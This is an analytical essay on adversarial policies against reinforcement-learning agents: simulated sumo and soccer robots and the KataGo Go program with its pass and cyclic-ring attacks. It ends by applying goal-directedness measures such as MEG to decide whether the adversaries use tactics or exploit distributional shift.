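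Neither tactics nor distributional shift explains these draws, because the adversary can jump without paying attention to the victim, and the victim does nothing wrong. Gleave and colleagues had changed the rule so that a wrestler lost if it fell while its opponent stood, so the same jump would have lost in their version.

### The kneeling wrestler

Falling loses a sumo match, so Gleave's adversary in Sumo Humans could not lie down. It learned to kneel stably in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. The adversaries trained against the other two victims won 62 and 45 per cent of their games, less often than ordinary wrestlers beat those victims.

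Gleave and colleagues call kneeling a "more high-level strategy" than the behaviour in the other games. It is certainly easier to describe. The wrestler stays low and lets its opponent fall over on its own, which a human might do on purpose. An observer could not identify any plan in the contorted goalkeeper's behaviour.

The adversary's kneeling is easy to describe, but it may not be a tactic, because it may not respond to what the victim does. If the adversary only needs to stay on its knees, a motionless body with the same shape and weight might win as often. The baseline opponents did not include one, so the results do not show how much of the adversary's success comes from reacting to the tackle.

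It is also unclear whether the victim falls because kneeling is unfamiliar. Wrestlers that trained against one another probably met few kneeling opponents, but a low, stable body is hard to knock over even with practice. The blinding results suggest that this stability plays a part. When the victim could not see its opponent, its share of games won or drawn against an adversary trained by Gleave's method rose only from 65 to 68 per cent. If the sight of a kneeling robot caused most of the losses, the gain would probably have been closer to those in the two games where the adversary lies down.

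Blinding the victim could remove one cause of defeat, confusion, but introduce another, because a wrestler needs to see its opponent to fight it. The small net change is therefore compatible with a large amount of confusion when the victim can see. The kneeling opponent's wins don't clearly favor either tactics or distributional shift as the explanation, and ordinary physical stability is a third possible cause.

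### Whether the adversary needs many joints

Research on image classifiers had suggested that inputs with more dimensions are easier to attack. Gleave and colleagues expected a robot to be more vulnerable, too, when the adversary controls more dimensions of its observation. They compared the two versions of sumo, in which an opponent observes 24 position values from a humanoid's joints and 15 from an ant's. As predicted, the adversaries did much worse as ants.

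The two bodies also differ in stability, not just in the number of joints. Gleave explained to Filan that an ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, so it can stay upright by applying a constant force at its joints, whereas a humanoid falls as soon as its balancing goes wrong. An ant might receive equally confusing observations but stay upright despite the bad decisions that follow. Filan suggested matching an ant adversary against a humanoid victim, which would keep the victim's balance problem the same while reducing what the adversary controls. Gleave agreed that this would be interesting, but his team had used only OpenAI's trained victims, which did not include one for such a match.

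Gleave also guessed in that interview that the attack would be hard to carry out in very simple environments, where the adversary can vary only an x and a y coordinate. Two years later, Lim and Soh found that an attack can succeed with just two coordinates (*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

The victim is a robot that moves two boxes onto a cart while a simulated human walks on the other side of a road. The robot observes the exact positions of everything that matters, and two of the numbers it observes give the human's position. It earns up to 6 points for the boxes and loses 0.005 points per time step, for up to 500 steps. Neither the robot nor the human can cross the road, and the human cannot touch the robot or the boxes, so the robot would lose nothing by ignoring the human.

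Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human that took random steps, and all five scored close to the maximum with this human. They then trained three adversarial humans against each robot, and mean scores fell by as much as 126 per cent. Scores could fall by more than 100 per cent because a robot that delivers nothing still incurs the time penalty and ends below zero. In a typical failure, the human loitered near a corner of the map, and the robot stopped on its way to the second box and did not move again before time ran out.

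Distributional shift is a convincing explanation here. A human that takes independent random steps covers little ground, so the robots had limited experience of humans in other places. Lim and Soh trained new robots alongside a human that walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning, so it covered much more of the map. These robots averaged at least 5.27 points in every pairing tested, and the adversarial effect disappeared. They still used the human's position in their calculations, since the network's weights on those inputs stayed well above zero. Lim and Soh suspect that broader experience taught the robots to respond correctly wherever the human stood, but say that this needs testing.

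The paper does not make clear whether the new robots faced newly trained adversaries or the old ones. If they faced the old ones, they may have other weak spots that nobody has looked for. Some adversaries also worked on robots they had not trained against, though not equally well on all of them. One would expect this if every robot had practised with the same limited kind of opponent.

Lim and Soh's robots had trained for 800,000 steps with a human that was not trying to beat them, whereas OpenAI's humanoids had trained for hundreds of millions of steps against opponents that were. Lim and Soh's result shows that an adversary can succeed without the extra joints and without any contact. But because their robots were so much less experienced, it does not refute the idea that more joints help an adversary.

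### Unusual activity in the victim's network

If an adversary wins by putting its victim in unfamiliar situations, the victim's network should behave unusually during those games. Gleave and colleagues had each victim play several opponents and recorded its network's activations, the numbers that the internal units produce, for 20,000 time steps against each opponent. Two layers of 64 units gave 128 numbers at each time step.

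They then fitted a statistical model to the activations that one ordinary opponent had produced. A Gaussian mixture model describes a cloud of points as a sum of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, here 20 of them:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

In this formula, $x$ is a list of 128 activations, $w_k$ is the weight of cluster $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the cluster's centre and shape. A low value of $p(x)$ means the network is in a state that rarely occurs against that ordinary opponent.

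The victim's activations were least likely when it played the adversary. In most games, its activations against other ordinary opponents were almost as likely as a held-out sample from play against the first ordinary opponent. Gleave and colleagues describe the activations against the adversary as highly off-distribution.

But the victim's activations were only slightly more likely against the random opponent than against the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, the random opponent almost always loses, while the adversary usually wins. Such a small difference in how unusual the activations are does not easily explain such a large difference in results. The result seems to depend on which unusual state the victim's network enters. Of a hundred equally unfamiliar postures, for example, only two might harm the victim.

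Gleave described the result differently to Filan, saying that the random opponent's activations were "much more likely" than the adversary's. If he was right, unfamiliarity would predict defeat better than the published result suggests. The published paper is more reliable, because Gleave was speaking from memory about an experiment that he said someone else had run.

In Sumo Humans, two ordinary opponents produced activations as unlikely as the random opponent's, which is another reason to interpret the measure cautiously. The model had learned what was normal against only one wrestler, so it also assigned low likelihood to activations against other competent wrestlers. Low likelihood under this model is a sign that an opponent differs from that wrestler, but the victim may still have met similar opponents in training.

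It is also uncertain whether the victim's unusual activations come before its failure or after it. A victim's input includes the state of its own body, so a robot that is toppling over will have unusual activations whatever made it topple. Some of the adversary's low score could therefore result from the victim's failure. The random opponent's score is harder to explain this way, at least in You Shall Not Pass, because the runner stays on its feet and wins.

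Gleave and colleagues also plotted the activations with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep neighbouring points together. For one kicker, the activations against the ordinary goalkeeper, the random one and the adversary fell in clearly separate regions. Those against the adversary were the most spread out, followed by those against the random goalkeeper. The separation agrees with the mixture model, but the spread is less informative because t-SNE does not preserve distances and Gleave and colleagues chose the setting that gave the clearest picture.

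Gleave also told Filan that a kicker might overreact to a cue that is normally useful. If the way a goalkeeper faces usually predicts which way it will dive, a kicker would learn to step to the other side when it sees the goalkeeper turn. If the adversary then twists its limbs into an extreme position, the same response could become so large that the kicker loses its balance. Gleave called this his best guess and said that nobody understood the failures well.

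The attack by Wu and colleagues aims directly at such overreactions. They added a term to the adversary's training objective:

$$L_{\text{ad}} = \lVert \hat a_\nu - a_\nu \rVert - \lVert \hat o_\nu - o_\nu \rVert.$$

Here $a_\nu$ and $o_\nu$ are the victim's next action and next observation, and $\hat a_\nu$ and $\hat o_\nu$ are predictions of what they would be if the adversary acted differently. The term is large when a small change in the victim's observation causes a large change in its action. Wu and colleagues gave the term more weight when the victim's decision depended heavily on the adversary's position. They estimated this dependence from a network they had trained to imitate the victim.

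Over eight runs of You Shall Not Pass, the varying weight raised the adversary's average win rate from about 50 to about 60 per cent. With a constant weight the rate stayed near 50 per cent, and with random weights it fell to about 40, so it helps to give more weight to the right moments in training. But the trained adversary does not necessarily time its actions to the victim's attention, because the estimate of that attention is used only in the training objective.

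The objective also penalises the adversary for changing the victim's observation, and the attack still improves. This fits the random opponent's results, where being very unusual helped little. The comparison is loose, however, because Wu and colleagues measure the change from what the victim would otherwise have seen at that moment, which may already have been very different from anything it saw in training.

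### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversary. The adversary's win rate dropped from 86 or 87 per cent (the paper gives both figures) to about 10 per cent. Since practice with this opponent removed most of the runner's errors, lack of practice is a plausible cause of them.

After this repair, the runner could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. Wu and colleagues found the same after retraining a runner against their own adversary. It won more than 95 per cent of games against that adversary but only about 16 per cent against an ordinary blocker. This may be because the runner learned to respond less to its opponent. The masked runner similarly does very well against the fallen robot but poorly against a blocker that actually blocks.

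Mixing the training games reduced the damage to the runner's normal play. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes retraining the runner in games split evenly between the adversary and an ordinary blocker. The retrained runner still resisted the adversary, and the ordinary blocker won 57 per cent of games, up from 48. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on features of its opponent that are useful in normal play but easy to manipulate. A runner that stopped using some of these features would resist the adversary better but play slightly worse otherwise.

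When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, by lying face down and tripping the runner. These adversaries also beat the original runner, so it had always been vulnerable to tripping, although the best of the first adversaries had won in another way. The researchers took the change as a sign of progress, because an adversary that could no longer win by confusing the runner had to make contact.

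The Berkeley internship project then retrained runners and blockers repeatedly and counted the contacts between them. The resulting blockers did the splits, lay on their backs or knocked the runner down with a hand. One group tripped the runner, so the number of contacts largely determined who won, while the other group won without touching it. Wins without contact therefore still occurred after repeated retraining, although some may have come against less experienced runners, because the project pooled victims from different stages.

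A win rate counts every fall as a loss, but counting contacts shows whether the runner tripped over its opponent or fell with nothing near it. If nothing was near it, the error needs to be explained by what the runner saw. An opponent's body is a physical obstacle, and a masked runner would presumably trip over it too.

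## Go programs beaten by a trap that novices can see

Tactics are easier to look for in Go than in robot contests. A robot may fall over for reasons that have little to do with its opponent, so it is hard to say what an adversary on the ground is doing. A Go program loses only by choosing bad moves, and an expert can replay the game to find the move that lost it. The victim is also far stronger in Go, since KataGo with search plays better than any human, while the robots, as Wang and colleagues note, had less than human ability.

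### Liberties, capture and scoring

Black and White take turns placing one stone on an empty point of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move once placed. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and a pair of adjacent stones there has six. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and then takes the group's stones off the board.

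A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A group is dead if its owner cannot prevent its capture. Players often leave dead stones on the board, since capturing them takes moves that could do more good elsewhere.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go. Each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point that only their stones surround. An empty region that touches both colours counts for neither side. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

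When people play, they agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. These computer rules have no such step, so with narrow exceptions, a stone that any human would consider dead still counts unless the opponent has captured it.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network produces two main outputs for each position. The policy gives a probability for each possible move, and the value estimates the chance of winning. KataGo plays about as well as a weak professional when it chooses moves from the policy alone.

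Tree search makes it much stronger. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly follows a line of play until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, which the network then evaluates. Each such step is one visit. At KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move $c$ from position $x$ with the highest

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, \hat\pi(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x) - 1}}{1 + S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far after $c$, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for $c$, and $S$ is the number of positions the search has examined from a given point onwards. The constant $\alpha$ sets how readily the search tries moves it has rarely examined. At the opponent's turns, the search follows the reply that looks worst for KataGo.

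Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the search has visited one move 99 times and another once. The first has an average value of 0.60 and a policy probability of 0.9, so it scores 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69. The second has a value of 0.50 and a probability of 0.05, but it scores 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75 because it has been visited only once, so it gets the next visit. If the policy had given the second move a probability of only 0.001, it would have scored about 0.505 and would not have been visited next. Search can correct the network's mistakes, but the network guides which moves are searched and evaluates almost every position the search reaches.

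The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million self-play games, learning to predict which moves its search would choose and who would win. They estimate that it becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues call their method victim-play. The adversary has its own network and its own search. Ordinary search plans against strong replies from the opponent, but the adversary's search samples each reply from KataGo's policy, so it plans against the moves that KataGo's network is likely to make.

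If a beginner would escape a trap with one obvious move, but KataGo's network gives that move a probability of 2 per cent, the adversary's search treats the trap as working 98 per cent of the time. A search that assumed good replies would reject the trap. The adversary can therefore learn moves that are bad against almost everyone except KataGo.

The adversary's forecast of KataGo's moves is nearly exact when KataGo plays without search, but KataGo plays better than forecast when it searches. Wang and colleagues also tried simulating KataGo's whole search at each of its turns, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

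The adversary's network starts with random weights and would lose almost every game to the finished KataGo. It can still learn something from a lost game because it shares KataGo's training method, which also teaches the network to predict details such as who will own each point of the board. Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once it could beat the newest network, they raised the threshold to 75 per cent and gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits.

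### Winning by a pass

The first adversary, called the pass-adversary, won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

*Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, describes how the adversary wins. The adversary takes one corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board and scatters weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones and win by a huge margin, but it passes first. The adversary then passes too, and the game ends. The adversary scores for its corner, where KataGo has no stones. KataGo gets nothing for the empty points in its much larger area, because the scattered stones touch them.

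A human might also pass in that position, expecting the opponent to concede that the scattered stones are dead. Wang and colleagues reject some people's suspicion that KataGo was only following this custom. They had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, its network receives the rules as part of its input, and it had trained under these rules at least as often as under any others. They also checked that passing caused the losses. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it did not pass.

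Where the pass-adversary puts its stones clearly matters, because it wins with either colour and often by more than 50 points, while the edge-playing program described earlier relied mostly on White's bonus points. But the only response its method plainly requires is to pass when KataGo passes, and the hand-written programs do that too. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudges these games because they are very unlike the ones it played against itself. Distributional shift is a good explanation for these wins, which involve very little tactical play.

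A small amount of search stops the attack in most games. A commenter on *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs* explains that KataGo's network has not learned to recognise every position where passing is dangerous, but a search that checks the opponent's reply can find that the pass loses. When KataGo used 16 visits, the adversary won only 8 per cent of games, even when it simulated KataGo's search in full.

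Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that forbids passing while it has a legal move outside territory that is already completely safe. The pass-adversary lost all 1,600 games against this defended version, which was otherwise about as strong as the original.

The rule also created a new weakness. In a situation called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever fills one first loses stones. Both players should pass, but the rule forbids the defended KataGo from passing. In one training run, an adversary that started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights learned to set up such positions repeatedly. It beat the defended KataGo but lost to the original. KataGo blunders in these games because the rule forbids the right move, not because the positions are unfamiliar.

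### Winning by a capture

Training from random weights against the defended KataGo produced the cyclic-adversary. It induces KataGo to build a cyclic group, a ring of connected stones, and then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the defended KataGo playing without search, and 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. With the passing rule removed, it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so unlike the seki adversary, it doesn't depend on that rule.

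When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Each move at that setting would take KataGo more than an hour on a powerful home computer. With so few games, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent, but even 58 per cent is remarkable against an opponent that far surpasses the best humans.

Strange play alone doesn't produce these results. Wang and colleagues tested their hand-written opponents (the edge player, the random player, Mirror Go, and a program that fills the board in a spiral) against the defended KataGo without search. Only Mirror Go ever won, and very rarely. As with the robots, a few strange positions may still be harmful, and training may have found them. Board size gives a more specific clue, because the cyclic-adversary builds its ring and wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

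### A trap over 170 moves

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur (6 dan) on the team, analysed a typical win in *Game analysis*. The defended KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and a slightly earlier version of the cyclic-adversary played White.

White opened badly. By move 9, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90 per cent, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human would have had a large advantage in that position.

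On move 20, White began to form a square of four stones in one quadrant of the board. By normal standards the stones were dead. White made most of its other moves close to the edge and let KataGo dominate the centre. Pelrine suspects this helped later, because KataGo was so strong there that it could safely leave several white moves unanswered.

On move 74, White began to use the "dead" stones in an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, KataGo's stones in the top left became an isolated group that formed a closed ring, with White stones both inside and outside it.

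Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with straightforward moves and won the game by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that any human of KataGo's usual strength would have found those moves at once, and that someone who had played for only a few months might have. KataGo did not play them, and after move 189 the ring could not escape. The game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

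The decoy on move 20 is the clearest sign of a tactic, because it prepares for a much later gain, while a posture that makes a robot fall needs no such preparation. The decoy loses points if White doesn't follow it up, and White gained nothing from it until about 170 moves later, when the ring could no longer be saved.

The adversary's losses also show how much it risks for the capture. *Cyclic attack* lists ten sample games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, mostly by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. Wang and colleagues explain that it either captures a large group or gives up almost the whole board in a failed attempt. An ordinary player who expected to lose the fight would try to keep some territory elsewhere.

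### How the attack changed during training

An expert on the team studied games from about ten points in the adversary's training to see how it had arrived at this method. Its opponents in these games were four versions of KataGo, ranging from a very early network to the newest one with 4,096 visits.

At first the adversary did well only against the earliest network. It won by capturing stones that KataGo had misjudged, usually very soon after the mistake, but the expert found no consistent strategy behind these captures. KataGo's early networks seem to have trouble judging liberties in many kinds of position, which gave the adversary many errors to exploit.

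Progress against stronger versions was slow. In the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a project member recalls that the team considered cancelling the run but kept it going, partly because some processors were idle. The win rate jumped a few days later.

After about 220 million training steps, the expert could describe a pattern. The adversary let KataGo build one very large group with few liberties and surrounded it with loose stones that KataGo could have captured. KataGo often made the capture of its group possible by filling one of the group's last two liberties to connect two parts of it. The group was sometimes a ring but more often was not. This attack almost never worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

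As the adversary improved against strong networks, it began to lose more often to the earliest one. According to the expert, the weak network kept making cautious moves when it was far ahead. It captured loose stones it could have ignored, and some of those captures happened to save the large group. A stronger KataGo used those turns to gain points elsewhere, which gave the adversary time to finish the trap. Human beginners also make many unnecessary defensive moves, because they cannot tell when a defence is needed.

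From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly used rings, but it struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps. The expert thought its traps were too shallow, meaning that the capture came so soon after KataGo's last chance to escape that a search could find it in advance. To beat KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary seemed to need a gap of at least three moves between that last chance and the capture.

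Wang and colleagues found that the gap kept growing. It averaged 6.4 moves in 25 wins by the version at 498 million steps against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves in 25 wins by the final version against KataGo with 10 million visits. Part of the increase could come from selection, since a deep search escapes shallow traps and the games in which it does so are not counted among the wins. Wang and colleagues think this effect is small, because the final adversary won about three-quarters of its games.

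The adversary could beat a version of KataGo that did not search by exploiting its short-range errors. It came to rely on a longer sequence of moves only when KataGo could search a few moves ahead, so how much an attack relies on tactics may depend on how well the victim defends against simpler attacks.

### A poor player whose method works for people

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, beat the final cyclic-adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. *Human games* reports that he also beat the pass-adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. The team then put the cyclic-adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. Kyu ranks improve from about 30 for a beginner to 1, just below the dan ranks.

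These games were slightly unfair to the adversary because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, even though the opponent was human. Wang and colleagues doubt that accurate predictions of human moves would have helped much, because the adversary also does poorly against some other versions of KataGo, but they did not test this.

Pelrine's success with the same method is harder to reconcile with the idea that the adversary has only found an odd arrangement of stones. Pelrine, the co-author who learned the attack from the adversary's game records, used it unaided against several programs. He places a small group for the opponent to surround, surrounds the resulting ring, and then makes the capture certain before the opponent defends. Meanwhile he has to hold enough of the remaining board for the capture to win the game. He beat the strongest program then available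 on the server in 14 of 15 games. In the other game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

The games differed too much for a fixed sequence of moves to win them all. Against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move completed the ring. In another game he let the server's program start with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. He won even though his decoy group was surrounded from the beginning and his encirclement had many gaps through which the program could have escaped.

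### Does the program respond, or does it remember?

Pelrine's wins show that a player can carry out the cyclic attack by responding to the opponent, but the adversary program might do it differently. In the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, an experienced Go player who had watched both argued that the program has memorised particular sequences for setting up the ring. It leaves openings that KataGo's network happens not to use, and even after reaching a winning position, it often blunders the win away several times before capturing the ring. People who use the attack, by contrast, usually close off every escape once they are winning.

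One of the paper's co-authors writes in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved* that earlier ways of beating top programs relied on repeating specific sequences, for example by finding a game the program had lost and replaying the key moves. The co-author says that, to the team's knowledge, this is the first attack to win consistently against strong search without repeating specific sequences.

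The two accounts are compatible, because a player can know an opponent's habits very well and still have to choose each move in response to what the opponent has just done. The ten losses that Pelrine examined suggest that the adversary does this. In all ten, it had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let KataGo save the group. Some of these failures occurred because the adversary's search modeled KataGo as playing without search and predicted that it would not defend, so the adversary did not treat the capture as urgent. When Pelrine's team had the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well, it found the right move.

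In those positions, changing the adversary's predictions of KataGo's play changed the adversary's move. A fixed script would have played the same move either way. The cyclic attack therefore has both features of a tactic, although transfer tests against other Go programs show that its responses fit one opponent much better than others.

### How rare the rings are

The attack also needs KataGo to misjudge the ring, which probably has a lot to do with how rarely such rings appear in training. In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, David Wu, who created KataGo, guesses that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. Small rings around a single eye are extremely common and cause no trouble. In top professional play, a notable large ring appears only every few years and is usually reported in Go news.

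A position can defeat KataGo even if no adversary brought it about. Wang and colleagues built one by hand in which Black can always win simply by connecting any two of its groups that White threatens to separate, and otherwise connecting any other two. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 per cent of the time. But that board looks nothing like a real game, and a normal opponent would never let it arise. The cyclic-adversary has to use its tactics to reach its harmful position through legal moves against an opponent that is free to play elsewhere.

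Rarity cannot fully explain KataGo's failure, because large rings are rare for humans too. Wu estimated that they occurred in at most 0.1 per cent of KataGo's 57 million training games, or about 57,000 games. Even a hundredth of that rate would give more than 500. Somebody who has played for a few months may never have seen a large ring, but can still count its liberties and notice that it is in danger. The failure must also depend on how KataGo's network evaluates a group, which would explain why Tseng and colleagues could still beat versions trained on such rings.

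## Measures of goal-directedness applied to adversaries

It is easier to say that the cyclic-adversary is trying to make KataGo build a ring than that a robot lying on the floor is trying to make a runner fall, although the same kind of training produced both. Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains or predicts behaviour, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure it. A measure that gave high scores to tactics and low scores to postures that merely confuse an inexperienced victim could help decide between the two explanations, but none of the measures below does this reliably.

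### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a system will do. One can take the physical stance and predict from the laws of physics and the system's composition, or take the intentional stance, treating the system as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, summarise Dennett's position as roughly that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is an agent, and that one can only ask how well that description works.

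Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, which saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, can play well by only reacting, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would still be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

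Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps what a system has observed and done to its next action. An agent is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed actions, and $M_d$ is the same for the device descriptions.

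They tested the method by moving a triangle around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent descriptions predicted its moves about 940 times better than the device descriptions. A 66-step route to a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach. Running in circles and following the walls both counted as a device's behaviour. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" predicts the wall-follower's moves better than the goal of avoiding walls does.

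The same calculation applies to the two toy adversaries, the robot that holds a harmful posture and the player that springs a four-turn trap. Suppose the robot chooses its posture afresh at every time step and always chooses the same one. Two of the 100 postures make the victim fall, so the goal "make the victim fall" gives the observed posture a probability of only one half at each step. As the posture repeats, a device description comes to predict it almost perfectly, so in a long enough game the method classifies the robot as a device. The trap is more like the thermostat, because the rule "give the matching answer" is about as simple as the goal "keep the victim in the trap".

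### Scoring the posture and the trap

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is a continuous score of how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases this measure on the same idea of Dennett's.

This requires a model of what pursuing the goal would look like, at every level of competence. For each average utility $u$ that is possible, they take the policy that achieves exactly $u$ and is otherwise as random as possible. Together these policies form the set $\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}$. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

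$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{m} \in \Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi^{m}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $D$ runs over the decisions, $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the system knows when it makes decision $D$, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has. The first logarithm measures how well the model predicts the actual choice, and the second how well random guessing does. For a single decision, the models have the form

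$$\pi^{m}(d \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\big),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more competent pursuit of the goal and $\beta = 0$ means choosing at random. A mouse that always goes left or right towards a piece of cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69. One that goes the right way 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19.

In the posture example, the adversary makes one choice out of 100, and the goal is to make the victim fall. The best-fitting model pursues that goal perfectly. Since two postures work equally well, it gives each a probability of 1/2, so the score is

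$$\ln\tfrac{1}{2} - \ln\tfrac{1}{100} = \ln 50 \approx 3.9 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit of information that natural logarithms give. In the trap, the adversary makes four choices between two answers, and only one answer is right each time. A perfect model predicts every choice with certainty, and the score is

$$4\left(\ln 1 - \ln\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 4 \ln 2 \approx 2.8 \text{ nats}.$$

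MEG therefore ranks a motionless body above an adversary that watches its victim and responds correctly four times.

The ranking depends on how hard it is to succeed by luck. A random chooser picks a harmful posture 1 time in 50 and gives four right answers 1 time in 16. A six-turn trap would score 6 ln 2, about 4.2, which is more than the posture scores. If the robot had 1,000 possible postures and still only two were harmful, holding one of them would score ln 500, about 6.2, even though the robot's behavior would be the same. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a larger decision problem allows a higher score, because it gives more opportunity to see evidence of a goal.

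Dividing each score by the maximum possible in its game does not reliably correct for this, because the result depends on how finely the options are listed. The posture gets ln 50 / ln 100, or 0.85, and the trap gets 1, which reverses the ranking. But if someone lists each posture in ten versions that differ only in the angle of a finger, there are 1,000 options, 20 of them harmful. The original score is still ln 50, but the maximum rises to ln 1,000, so the corrected score drops to 0.57 even though the finger's angle makes no difference to the victim.

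MacDermott and colleagues found the same dependence on difficulty when they scored optimal policies on a grid of 40 squares, where the agent has to reach a goal without the wind blowing it off a cliff. Enlarging the goal from one square to two lowered the score from 37.8 to 21.4. By the same reasoning, a trained goalkeeper's wins in the robots' penalty shoot-out are weaker evidence of goal-directedness than the fallen blocker's wins in You Shall Not Pass, because even a goalkeeper that moves at random often wins.

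MEG detects responses to the victim when they affect the result. A replay of old answers wins the trap 1 time in 16, no more often than guessing, and scores 0. Against the victim that goes left 90 per cent of the time, a script that always gives the answer to "left" wins about 66 per cent of games. If the adversary goes on choosing answers after the victim escapes, the model that best fits the script also wins 66 per cent, and the script scores about 1.2. The responsive adversary still scores 2.8.

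The score also depends on the choice of goal. If the goal is to hold the posture the robot actually holds, the robot scores ln 100, or 4.6, which is higher than its score for making the victim fall. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that if a system influences an outcome only through some intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for controlling that variable as for controlling the outcome. They also warn that any deterministic policy can get the maximum score for its own actions if the choice of goal is flexible enough.

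That warning assumes that the goal may depend on what the system observed. If the goal may depend only on the adversary's answers and not on the victim's moves, the responsive adversary in the trap scores 0, because its answers alone look random. The posture, by contrast, is predictable without reference to the victim. Comparing scores for different goals therefore separates the two cases better than either adversary's score for winning does.

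### The same pose against a new victim

Now replace the robot's victim with one that has two different weak postures. The old pose makes the new victim fall 1 per cent of the time, like 97 other postures. The best-fitting model is now one that tries to fail. It spreads its probability evenly over the 98 harmless postures, and the score is

$$\ln\tfrac{1}{98} - \ln\tfrac{1}{100} \approx 0.02.$$

The score is slightly above 0 because predictable failure raises MEG as much as predictable success does. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version in which the score is negative when a policy does worse than chance. That version would give −0.02 here.

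The adversary's score has fallen from 3.9 to almost nothing, although the adversary itself hasn't changed. Once the attacker holds the victim's policy fixed, the victim's reactions are part of the environment, and the score measures how well the adversary's policy fits that environment. A high score against one victim shows that the pose is one of the few that work against that victim, but not whether the adversary would look for another pose if this one stopped working.

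A low score against one new victim is not decisive either. In the trap, an adversary that answers correctly keeps its score of 2.8 against any victim that misjudges the position, whatever that victim's habits of going left or right. But if the new victim sees through the trap, the adversary can no longer affect the outcome, and MEG is always 0 when a system cannot affect the outcome.

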